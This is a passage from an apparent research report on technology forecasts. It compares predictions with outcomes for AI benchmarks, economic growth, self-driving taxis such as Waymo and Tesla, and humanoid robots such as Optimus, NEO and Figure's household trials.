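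Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which players must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments for themselves, rose just as suddenly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on that setup, Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

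A score below 1% gave no sign that a score of 79% was only eight months away, so it is risky to infer from a very low first score that a test will last for years. Without a set of forecasts recorded in March, we can't tell from these scores how wrong people were.

### Forecasts of the economy

Economists expect much less change in the economy than in AI itself. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the American public. The average economist gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress in AI capabilities by 2030. Yet the median forecast in every group was that the American economy would grow by 2.5% a year, only half a percentage point above the typical medium-run projection. Economists' reasons for not expecting faster growth included slow adoption, an ageing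 population and shortages of infrastructure.

Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen if AI progressed rapidly and surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks. In that case, experts expected the economy to grow by around 4% a year, doubling in about 18 years. They expected the share of adults working or seeking work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of that fall to AI. Binder's figure of output doubling in a year or two is for an economy that already has the machines, while the experts were forecasting one that would still have to build and install them.

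Experts disagreed about the long run mostly because they held different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would exist. Evidence of high capability, such as an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, should therefore do little to bring their economic forecasts together.

The scenarios, which the expert panel also used, are of limited use for forecasting hardware because each one combines progress in software with progress in robots. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days, robots wash dishes as fast as people do, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can. Someone who expects excellent software and clumsy robots, which is roughly the situation in late 2026, has to pick the closest scenario even though none fits well. As a result, readers can't tell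 from the answers how much of the expected growth depends on robots.

### Why AI came early and hydrogen late

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated software and overestimated hardware, but this contrast may partly reflect what the questions measured. The AI questions were about capability, while the climate questions were about the price of hydrogen and the tonnes of carbon dioxide captured in a year, which depend on companies building plants and finding customers. If the tournament had asked for the best laboratory result in carbon capture and the share of firms that relied on AI, the contrast might have been much smaller.

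Hardware probably explains part of the difference between mathematics and carbon capture. A computer can check a proof, and a company can run the same program thousands of times a day, so researchers learn quickly from mistakes. Panel members who gave high forecasts for the Millennium problems often mentioned that mathematics can be verified. A carbon-capture company has to build a plant to find out how well it works, and then needs someone to pay for the carbon it removes.

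Forecasters' habits may explain some of the rest. Superforecasters earned their reputations mainly on geopolitical questions, where starting from how often something has happened before often works well. That habit works badly when a technology improves so quickly that its past is a poor guide to next year. But it doesn't explain the climate errors, because a forecaster who assumed that carbon capture would stay tiny would have done very well.

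The evidence on physical technology is also thin. Hydrogen and carbon capture are industrial technologies that depend on subsidies and energy prices, so we can learn little from them about household robots or smart glasses. The panel's robotaxi forecasts resolve at the start of 2028 and 2031. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 112 people gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video will be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*). That question is still open, and it covers only whether such a robot is on sale, not whether it is in routine use.

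### What AI company leaders predicted

Murphy and colleagues compare the panel's forecasts with public claims by the heads of AI companies, who expected far more progress. Few of these claims have reached their deadlines. Elon Musk, who runs xAI and Tesla, wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. He didn't define intelligence, but on any broad definition he was wrong about the date, because three months after his deadline people could solve every ARC-AGI-3 environment while the best models failed at nearly all of them.

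In January 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem and might need a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, on the flow of fluids. The Riemann proof came 22 months after he spoke, from a rival company and on a different problem, so it doesn't fulfil his claim. But anyone who took him seriously, as Mayland did, had a better idea than the median expert of how soon AI would solve such a problem.

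In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Two months later Anthropic forecast that systems would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including mathematics, by 2027. That forecast now looks sound for mathematics. "Almost all things" is a much harder standard, because it would seem to include plumbing and housework. Amodei also claimed that AI would do 90% of coding within six months, which one panel member called a "fantastic dud".

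It is too early to judge several other claims. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected artificial general intelligence during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In August 2025 Hassabis said it was five to ten years away, possibly closer to five. Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. Leaders gain from bold promises, but they can also see unreleased systems, which may be why some of them forecast progress in mathematics more accurately than the panel did.

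That advantage matters less for forecasts that depend on factories. In August 2025 Musk called it "about right" that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. The world has more than three billion workers, and Denain and Rivière thought that making even 15 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would take unusual luck. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, a professional forecaster likewise writes that eliminating seven million jobs in a single group of occupations will take "a lot of robots".

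## Case history: self-driving cars

Between 2012 and 2020, company leaders publicly set many deadlines for self-driving cars. Nearly all of those deadlines have passed, and the companies missed most of them. But driverless taxis now give more than half a million rides a week in American cities, so the case also offers evidence about how fast a machine spreads once it works.

### From a van near Munich to taxis near Phoenix

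In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team at the Bundeswehr University Munich sent a Mercedes van full of cameras and computers down an empty stretch of motorway at up to 96 km/h. By 1995 they had a car that drove itself for about 95% of a journey of more than 1,500 km between Munich and Denmark, though a human had to drive the rest.

In November 2007 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held its Urban Challenge on a closed air base in California, where robot cars had to obey traffic rules among other vehicles. Eleven teams started the 60-mile course and six finished it. Google hired several veterans of DARPA's races in 2009, and by August 2012 the company's self-driving cars had covered 300,000 miles with a person ready to take over.

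Google first planned a system that would drive private cars on motorways and hand control back to the driver when necessary. It lent test cars to employees and filmed them. John Krafcik, who later ran the project, told reporters in 2017 that the employees had put on make-up, played with their phones and in one case fallen asleep. The engineers decided that people could not supervise a car that rarely needed them, and gave up on the handover. Driverless cars are easier to run as taxis, because the company can choose the streets, service the vehicles every night and keep staff on call. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. In October 2020 it opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area.

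### What the companies promised

Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, said of self-driving cars in September 2012 that you could "count on one hand the number of years until ordinary people can experience this". In August 2016 Ford announced a "high-volume, fully autonomous" car with no steering wheel or pedals, for ride-hailing in 2021. A month later John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, wrote that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years, and that by 2025 "private car ownership will all-but end in major U.S. cities".

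General Motors told investors in November 2017 that Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary, would launch a large taxi service in dense cities in 2019. In April 2019 Elon Musk said he was very confident that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis the following year.

| Promise | Due | Nearest event | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, September 2012: ordinary people can ride | September 2017 | Waymo opens to the public near Phoenix, October 2020 | 1.6 |
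| General Motors, November 2017: city taxi service | End of 2019 | Cruise charges for night rides in San Francisco, June 2022 | 2.2 |
| Tesla, April 2019: robotaxis | End of 2020 | First rides in Austin with no employee aboard, January 2026 | 4.0 |
| Lyft, September 2016: most rides | September 2021 | Still open | At least 2.0 |
| Ford, August 2016: driverless car in service | End of 2021 | Ford closes its self-driving venture, October 2022 | None |

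These ratios understate the companies' delays. Cruise's service was not large at first, with about 30 cars running late at night in part of the city. Tesla still does not have the million robotaxis it promised, and the ratio for that part of the promise is already about 4.5.

Brooks keeps a chart of twenty predictions that executives made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count not one has come true, even late. His standard is strict, because he does not count a car with remote human help as what the executives promised. He also chose predictions by major executives, who had more reason than most engineers to sound confident.

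Cruise lasted less than three years as a paid service. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits and accused it of misrepresenting how safe its cars were. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it closed the taxi business in December 2024.

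### How fast Waymo has grown

Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, and in March 2026 it reported more than 500,000. Dividing the 22 months by the number of doublings in a tenfold rise gives the doubling time:

22 ÷ log₂(10) ≈ 22 ÷ 3.32 ≈ 6.6 months

If that pace had continued, Waymo would have been giving about 1.15 million rides a week by November 2026. That month, the company still put the figure at "over half a million" in a statement quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

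California publishes more exact numbers. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports a record 1,528,823 rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, up 50% from a year earlier. At that rate, rides double about every 20 months, so growth in the state has slowed to roughly a third of the earlier national pace. The weekly figure was only 8% above April's, and rides over the summer quarter fell 3%. New cities outside California may be growing faster, but California supplies most of Waymo's rides.

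Hubbard links the weak summer to a pause in freeway service that began in May. Weak demand may also have contributed. Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles in California than in the previous quarter but gave fewer rides, and the share of miles with no rider aboard rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Uber and Lyft drivers also cover many of their miles without a passenger. In 2019 the consultancy Fehr & Peers found that they carried one for between 54% and 62% of their miles in six American regions, slightly more than Waymo's 52%. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than riders, or may have been preparing new areas, but the data don't show which explanation is right.

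Waymo's fleet has grown quickly. City estimates that Brooks cites for August 2025 add up to about 1,800 cars. A Bloomberg breakdown for September 2026, which Herger (2026) reproduces in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, adds up to at least 3,800, with more than 1,200 around San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. By November 2026 Waymo was carrying passengers in 15 metropolitan areas, up from five at the end of 2025.

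Half a million rides a week is about 71,000 a day, or only 0.5% of the 13.6 million daily US ride-hailing trips that the expert panel's organisers assumed. At the 2024–2026 growth rate, Waymo alone would take about three years to reach 20%, the share that the median expert forecast for 2030. At California's recent growth rate, it would have less than 3% by the end of 2030.

Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. Even if Waymo's cars drove twice as far nationally as in California, they would account for fewer than one in 10,000 of those miles.

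There is also little sign yet of a profitable business. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. The division contains other ventures, so Waymo's own loss may be smaller. Investors still seem confident. They put $16 billion into the company in February, and it borrowed another $5 billion in October, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026).

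### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese services

Tesla started its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. In October, Musk said Tesla would have 500 cars there by the end of the year, but a month later he spoke only of doubling a fleet of about 30. Since January 2026, Tesla has also given rides with no employee aboard, although staffed vehicles followed some of these cars at first.

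Tesla's robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles by July, according to Compton's *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (2026). By 18 October the total had reached 3.1 million, an eightfold rise in three months, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), which draws on the company's safety report. Tesla was then adding about half a million miles a week, roughly a fifth of what Waymo drove in California alone. In December Tesla announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this may include miles driven with a supervisor.

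Baidu's Apollo Go is the largest Chinese robotaxi service. Baidu reported 3.1 million rides with nobody at the wheel in the third quarter of 2025 and more than 250,000 a week that October, a scale comparable to Waymo's. Its rivals Pony.ai and WeRide each ended 2025 with about a thousand robotaxis.

The services differ in where they put their human staff:

| Service | Person in the car | People elsewhere |
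|---|---|---|
| Waymo | None | Remote staff advise the car; local workers fix problems on the street |
| Zoox (owned by Amazon) | None; its cars have no steering wheel | Remote staff advise the car |
| Tesla in Texas and Florida | None on rides it counts as unsupervised | Remote operators can advise the car or take control |
| Tesla in California | A safety driver | Not needed for routine driving |
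| Apollo Go and Pony.ai in China | None in their driverless services | Remote staff help when a car is stuck |

Comparisons of fleet size can mislead. In November 2026 Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on the Texas register of driverless cars and Waymo had 1,321, but Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) points out that a registered car may not be carrying riders. In California Tesla has more cars on the road than Zoox, but Tesla's all have human drivers, so the state regulates the service like a limousine company.

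### What counts as driverless

Brooks's 2018 forecasts assumed cars that needed no human help, and he objects that Waymo relies on three groups of people. Customer agents talk to riders. Remote staff look through a car's cameras and tell it, for example, to stop trying to turn right and go left instead. Gig workers earn about $20 for errands such as shutting a door that a passenger has left open.

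Waymo replies that its remote staff answer questions and make suggestions while the car stays in control. SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines levels of automation, distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person gives advice, from remote driving, in which a person steers or brakes. Under the standard, a car that gets only advice can still qualify as fully automated within its operating area.

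Tesla's case is less clear. Its safety report includes crashes in which a remote operator had taken control, which is teleoperation. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critic's reading of federal crash reports, counts five crashes in which remote operators had intervened. Five crashes cannot show how often remote operators intervene on ordinary trips.

How often the cars need help matters more for forecasting than what they are called. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that robotaxis were believed to call on a human every few miles. Hubbard's figures for California show a much lower rate. Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter, or once every 206 miles. They may have requested help more often than that, since a car can presumably ask a question without stopping.

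If each stop took five minutes of someone's time, the work would fill about 18 eight-hour shifts a day. The same fleet gave 44,000 rides a day, which would take about 2,200 taxi drivers at 20 rides each. On an average day, then, remote assistance requires only a tiny part of the labour that the cars save.

Average performance, however, is a poor guide to how the cars will perform on a bad day. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and stopped Waymo cars blocked intersections. Waymo said its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a human to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and sent so many requests at once that staff fell behind.

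Waymo said it had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and that it would now give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. Brooks interprets this as Waymo removing a safety check because it had too few people to carry it out. Both accounts may be accurate. Each human-driven taxi has its own driver in an emergency, but a remote team that is large enough for normal days can be too small when cars across the fleet need help at once.

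### Freeways and floods

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company paused freeway service the next day, recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles in June for a software update, and returned to freeways in late July.

The update did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on Highway 101, and a day later another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the encounters on Highway 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other cities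 and says it is working with officials to resume them.

Flooded roads and heavy rain have also caused problems for Waymo. It recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May and updated their software after a car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, but later had to pause its service in Atlanta when a car did the same there. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the company stopped service in that city on 18 November because cars were getting stuck in heavy rain. Waymo had recalled about 3,000 cars for a different problem in December 2025, after several passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing.

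All of these situations are ordinary. A human driver encounters roadworks every week, and a fleet of 4,000 cars encounters them all day. Two of the faults returned after Waymo had released a fix, which is the best evidence in this case that the last improvements in reliability will be slow.

### Are the cars safer than people?

Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published the method in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians.

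Insurance claims are a partly separate check, because they depend on who was liable. In 2024, researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that in 25.3 million miles of driving, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers.

Waymo employees took part in both studies. Nearly all the driving was on city streets, so the results are weak evidence about freeways. Empty cars have nobody inside to injure, which lowers Waymo's injury rate regardless of how well the cars drive. But empty cars can't explain the drop in injuries to pedestrians or in claims for damaged property, so the advantage on city streets is probably real and large.

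Waymo's cars have not driven far enough to compare their death rate reliably with that of human drivers. About 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have had only two or three deaths in the 200 million miles that Waymo's cars have covered.

More recent figures support the same conclusion. In California, Waymo reported 201 collisions of any kind in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, even though its cars drove farther. In Los Angeles, the number of accidents tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the crash rate per mile fell, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

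Good crash statistics also don't resolve the DMV's objection. They don't include a car that speeds past a road crew without hitting anyone, but a regulator can reasonably act on such behavior before somebody dies.

Tesla has published less data. It reports that its cars drove 3.1 million miles with no employee aboard, and that no one was injured in a crash where the Tesla made first contact. It estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. If that estimate is right, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison is fair only if Tesla applied the same first-contact rule to the human drivers.

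### A late technology or a different product?

Driverless taxis took 1.6 to 4 times as long to arrive as their makers forecast, and the private car that takes its owner anywhere has not arrived. In a 2015 talk Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, said his team was committed to making sure that his eldest son, then 11, would not need a driving licence four and a half years later. Nearly twelve years have passed and that goal has not been met, so the delay ratio is at least 2.6. Most families who travel without a human driver do so on single rides in cars they do not own.

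Tesla is now trying to sell the original product, a self-driving car that people can own. Its two-seat Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals and costs $29,990, plus $299 a month for the software it needs to move. On 3 December, Musk said that Tesla would sell "a few" that month and that it had not finished the software an owner needs to avoid getting stuck (Levin, *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*). For now, owners can use the car only inside Tesla's taxi zones in Texas and Florida and cannot rent it out, according to International Business Times' *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026).

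Cautious forecasters were right to doubt the promises, but their forecasts have been less accurate since the taxis began to work. Brooks's date of 2032 for a service like Waymo's was too late, if remote assistance is acceptable. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was years away from any realistic deployment of a car without controls, but Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin on 3 September, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which opened an inquiry into whether the car meets federal safety standards. In mid-2026 Brooks expected Waymo to reach ten cities by the end of the year, but it was in 15 by the autumn. His forecast that fifty big cities would not have such taxis before 2028 still looks likely to hold, since Waymo would have to more than triple its number of markets in 2027.

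In 2018 Waymo agreed to buy up to 20,000 Jaguars by about 2022 and said they could give a million rides a day. Its next large test is its plan to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, five times its present fleet, according to a report summarised in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). If it succeeds, the delay ratio for the fleet will be a little over 2. A million rides a day would take longer, because it would require 50 rides per car per day and Waymo's cars now average about 18.

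## Case history: household and humanoid robots

Self-driving cars were late even though their makers could add sensors and software to a machine that already worked. Makers of household robots also have to develop the machine itself, including its hands. Forecasters have been promising household robots for much longer than self-driving cars.

### From Rosey to the Roomba

In 1962 the American cartoon *The Jetsons* gave a family of the future a robot maid called Rosey. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, was hardly more cautious when he wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Sixty-one years later they still can't, so the delay ratio is at least 3. In 2007 Bill Gates wrote in *A Robot in Every Home* that South Korea's information ministry hoped to put a robot in every home there by 2013.

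In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected that by 2010 person-sized robots would do simple chores such as vacuuming, dusting and taking out the rubbish. Vacuuming came early, in 2002, when iRobot, a company Brooks had co-founded, began selling the Roomba, a floor-cleaning disc rather than a person-sized robot. For a person-sized robot that does several chores, the delay ratio is already about 2.5.

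Honda unveiled ASIMO, a child-sized walking robot, in 2000. Later versions could run, climb stairs and pour a drink, but Honda built only about a hundred, never sold them to households, and retired the robot in 2022. SoftBank's Pepper went on sale to Japanese consumers in 2015. It could talk and gesture but could hardly pick anything up. Many businesses used it to greet customers. SoftBank made 27,000 and stopped production in 2020.

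The company behind Jibo, a talking tabletop robot, raised millions of dollars from the public in July 2014 and promised delivery by the end of 2015. Buyers began to receive it in autumn 2017, after a little more than twice the promised wait. By then Amazon's much cheaper Echo speaker could do most of what Jibo did, and the company closed about a year later.

Robot vacuums are the exception, with tens of millions sold. A vacuum needs no hands, works on a flat floor and does little harm when it misses a spot, so it can be useful even if it is much less reliable than a robot that handles plates would need to be. Even so, iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 after years of Chinese competition.

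### Moravec's paradox and the human hand

Moravec had described the underlying difficulty in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to perfect sight and movement, so people see and move without effort, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. This observation is now known as Moravec's paradox.

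Moravec's paradox, that skills easy for people are often hard for machines and vice versa, describes 2026 well. That year, a mathematician working with Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, while one of the best household robots failed nearly half of its trials at chores such as folding towels. But a forecaster can't tell from the paradox how long a skill will stay hard for machines. Recognising objects in photographs was a standard example until neural networks became good at it in the 2010s. Robots have also improved quickly at walking and running. At Beijing's humanoid half marathon in April 2026, some robots ran faster than people, and 38% of the teams used fully autonomous navigation, according to IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026).

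Robot hands have improved more slowly, partly because hands depend on touch. The skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, and most robots can sense far less through touch. In an experiment by the Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson, a woman took a match from a box and lit it within seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she needed about four times as long, although she could still see the match and move her fingers normally.

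Durability is another problem. A robot's fingertips have to be soft enough to hold delicate things, but they take constant wear and, unlike skin, don't heal. In a factory pilot at BMW, a robot made by the American company Figure moved about 72 metal parts an hour. At that pace, a hand working 16 hours a day would make about 420,000 grasps a year.

The third difficulty is a shortage of training data. Language models learned from text that people had already written, whereas almost nobody had recorded what hands do and feel. The roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) calls this a "100,000-year data gap", because a person would need about that long to read the text used to train a large language model.

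### Optimus, date by date

Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus has the best-documented series of missed dates. Elon Musk announced it in 2021. When Tesla showed a prototype in September 2022, he expected to take orders in three to five years, but his later forecasts were bolder.

| Date | What Musk expected |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | Robots working in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024; deliveries to other companies in 2025 |
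| July 2024 | Useful robots inside Tesla in 2025; high production for other companies, "hopefully", in 2026 |
| January 2025 | Several thousand robots doing useful things by the end of 2025; sales to other companies from the second half of 2026 |
| January 2026 | Significant production from about the end of 2026 |
| October 2026 | Deliveries to other companies from about the end of 2027 |

The two 2024 forecasts come from Morris (2024). In January 2025 Musk said Tesla's internal plan called for roughly 10,000 robots that year. He also said the company would "probably not" reach that number and would end up with several thousand (Fortune, 2025), so it is fairer to score him on the lower number. He called his date for outside sales a "very rough guess" but said he was confident the robots would do useful things.

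A year later, when an analyst asked Musk how many robots were working in Tesla's factories, he gave no number, according to Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026). He said Optimus was still in research and development, had done some basic tasks, and was not in use "in a material way".

Outsiders' estimates of how many humanoids Tesla built or shipped in 2025 vary widely, but even the highest is about a tenth of the company's internal plan. The consultancy Omdia put Tesla among several makers that shipped 150 to 500 each (CGTN, 2026). The research firm Counterpoint estimated Tesla's share of installations at nearly 5% (Robotics and Automation News, 2026), which would be about 800 robots. Two people in the supply chain told Fast Company Middle East that Tesla had built close to 1,000 before production halted.

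In April 2026 Musk said that Optimus production at the Fremont factory in California would begin in late July or August and would be "quite slow" at first, according to Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026). Tesla announced on 21 October that production had begun. In its third-quarter report, the company called these robots its first of production quality but gave no unit count or price, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026).

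On the same day, Musk moved deliveries outside Tesla to about the end of 2027. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that he said the hands, the robot's durability and its AI all needed more work. One of his aims is a robot that doesn't wear out after a month of use. Tesla has installed most of a line designed to make a million robots a year, but Musk expects to need at least another year to reach that rate. On 4 December, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (EconoTimes) reported a similar date for large-scale production.

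Between April 2024 and October 2026, the latest date for outside deliveries slipped 24 months, from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027. Tesla therefore got only six months closer to its first delivery in 30 months. If the date kept slipping at that rate, the first delivery would come in about 2032. That is probably too pessimistic, because Tesla now has a production line that it lacked in 2024, but it is a reason to treat late 2027 as the early end of the range. If Tesla does deliver then, Musk's 2022 forecast will have been nearly right, and his 2024 forecast will have a delay ratio of about 2.2.

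### Who buys humanoids

Chinese companies sell far more humanoids than Tesla, and their output has grown very fast. Omdia counted about 13,000 shipped worldwide in 2025 (Ngo, 2026, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*), while IDC counted more than 18,000. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Another 16,000 shipped in the third quarter (IT之家, 2026, *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力*).

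Shipment counts disagree partly because "humanoid" has no agreed definition. Some counts include robots on wheels, and many of the walking robots are small. AgiBot, the largest maker, shipped about 5,200 humanoids in 2025, of which only 1,300 were full-size, according to IDC figures in CGTN (2026). A Chinese industry report put China's shipments for the first half of 2026 at more than 40,000, nearly twice Counterpoint's figure for the whole world, according to 世界新聞網's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量* (2026).

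Who bought the robots matters more than how many were shipped. Besides the 60% or more that went to entertainment, research and data collection in the first half of 2026, Counterpoint found that about 19% went to reception and guide work, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. That leaves at most 3%, or about 660 robots, for all other uses, including homes. Even the 4,000 or so in factories and warehouses were mostly for trials, since a Counterpoint director described both uses as being at the proof-of-concept stage in December.

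A rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, classed more than 70% of shipments in the same six months as industrial or commercial, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The two firms may be describing similar sales, because a robot that a shop rents to dance at its opening could count as either entertainment or commercial use.

Guide work was the main source of growth in the third quarter. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks in China by the end of the year. This market is real, but it resembles the one Pepper served, and a robot can greet visitors without skilled hands. Rising shipments are therefore weak evidence that humanoids can do housework, although they are good evidence that companies can manufacture them.

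Agility Robotics, an American company whose robots carry containers in warehouses, shows how small the market for robots that do physical work still is. It reported revenue of $174,362 for the first half of 2026 and sold no robots in that period, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Investors valued it at $2.5 billion when it listed in November. It has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, but the buyer is a related party and deliveries start in 2027. AgiBot took in about $294 million in the same half-year, as City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* reports.

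Sales to consumers may be about to rise. PrimeBOT, a Chinese company, began delivering "personal robots" in October 2026 at about $3,000 each and had built 10,000 by early November, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. These robots could outnumber all earlier household humanoids. However, they are sold as companions and assistants, and the founder of Unitree, AgiBot's largest rival, expects commercial services to adopt robots faster than households do.

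### The person behind the robot

The American company 1X opened orders for its household robot NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. When The Wall Street Journal tested it that month, an employee in a virtual-reality headset controlled the robot for every task, as SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports. Even with a person in control, NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing the dishwasher, according to SMARTmania.

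The head of 1X said NEO would do most tasks on its own in 2026, though not well at first. In October 2026 the company still promised only "basic autonomy" and said American deliveries would start that year, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Owners have to book remote sessions for harder chores, and 1X can use the recordings to train its AI. NEO can't clean rooms that owners mark as off limits.

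A remote worker who advises a stopped Waymo taxi for a few minutes can help many cars in a day, but a teleoperator can control only one robot at a time. If an operator cost $20 an hour, NEO's $499 monthly fee would pay for about 25 hours, less than one hour a day, with nothing left for the robot. NEO can therefore provide cheap household help only if owners rarely need the operators.

Other makers depend on teleoperation too. Unitree has told customers that most tasks will need it while the robots are in training, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. Optimus robots served drinks at a Tesla event in October 2024 while people remotely controlled some of the robots' actions, which Musk didn't mention on stage.

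Figure's BMW pilot shows what a humanoid can do in a simpler setting. Over ten months in 2025, the robot placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours of operation. BMW added safety barriers and partitions around it. The robot did useful work on a production line, but it repeated one job with known parts in a fixed place, as ordinary industrial robots have done for decades.

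### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure ran the best recent test of housework in September 2026. It took robots using its new AI model, Helix 2.5, into 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where it had collected no data. The robots did three chores: putting 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, folding towels and making a bed.

Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure set strict rules before the test and used the same version of the model for each chore in every home. The toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore, and it failed if a person had to step in for safety. The robot had up to a minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel.

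The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. Figure also tested a model with the same design and training on the three chores, but without first training it on Index, a large collection of videos of people doing everyday things. That model succeeded in 9% of trials. Because the training on Index was the only difference, the gap is strong evidence that robots can learn from watching people.

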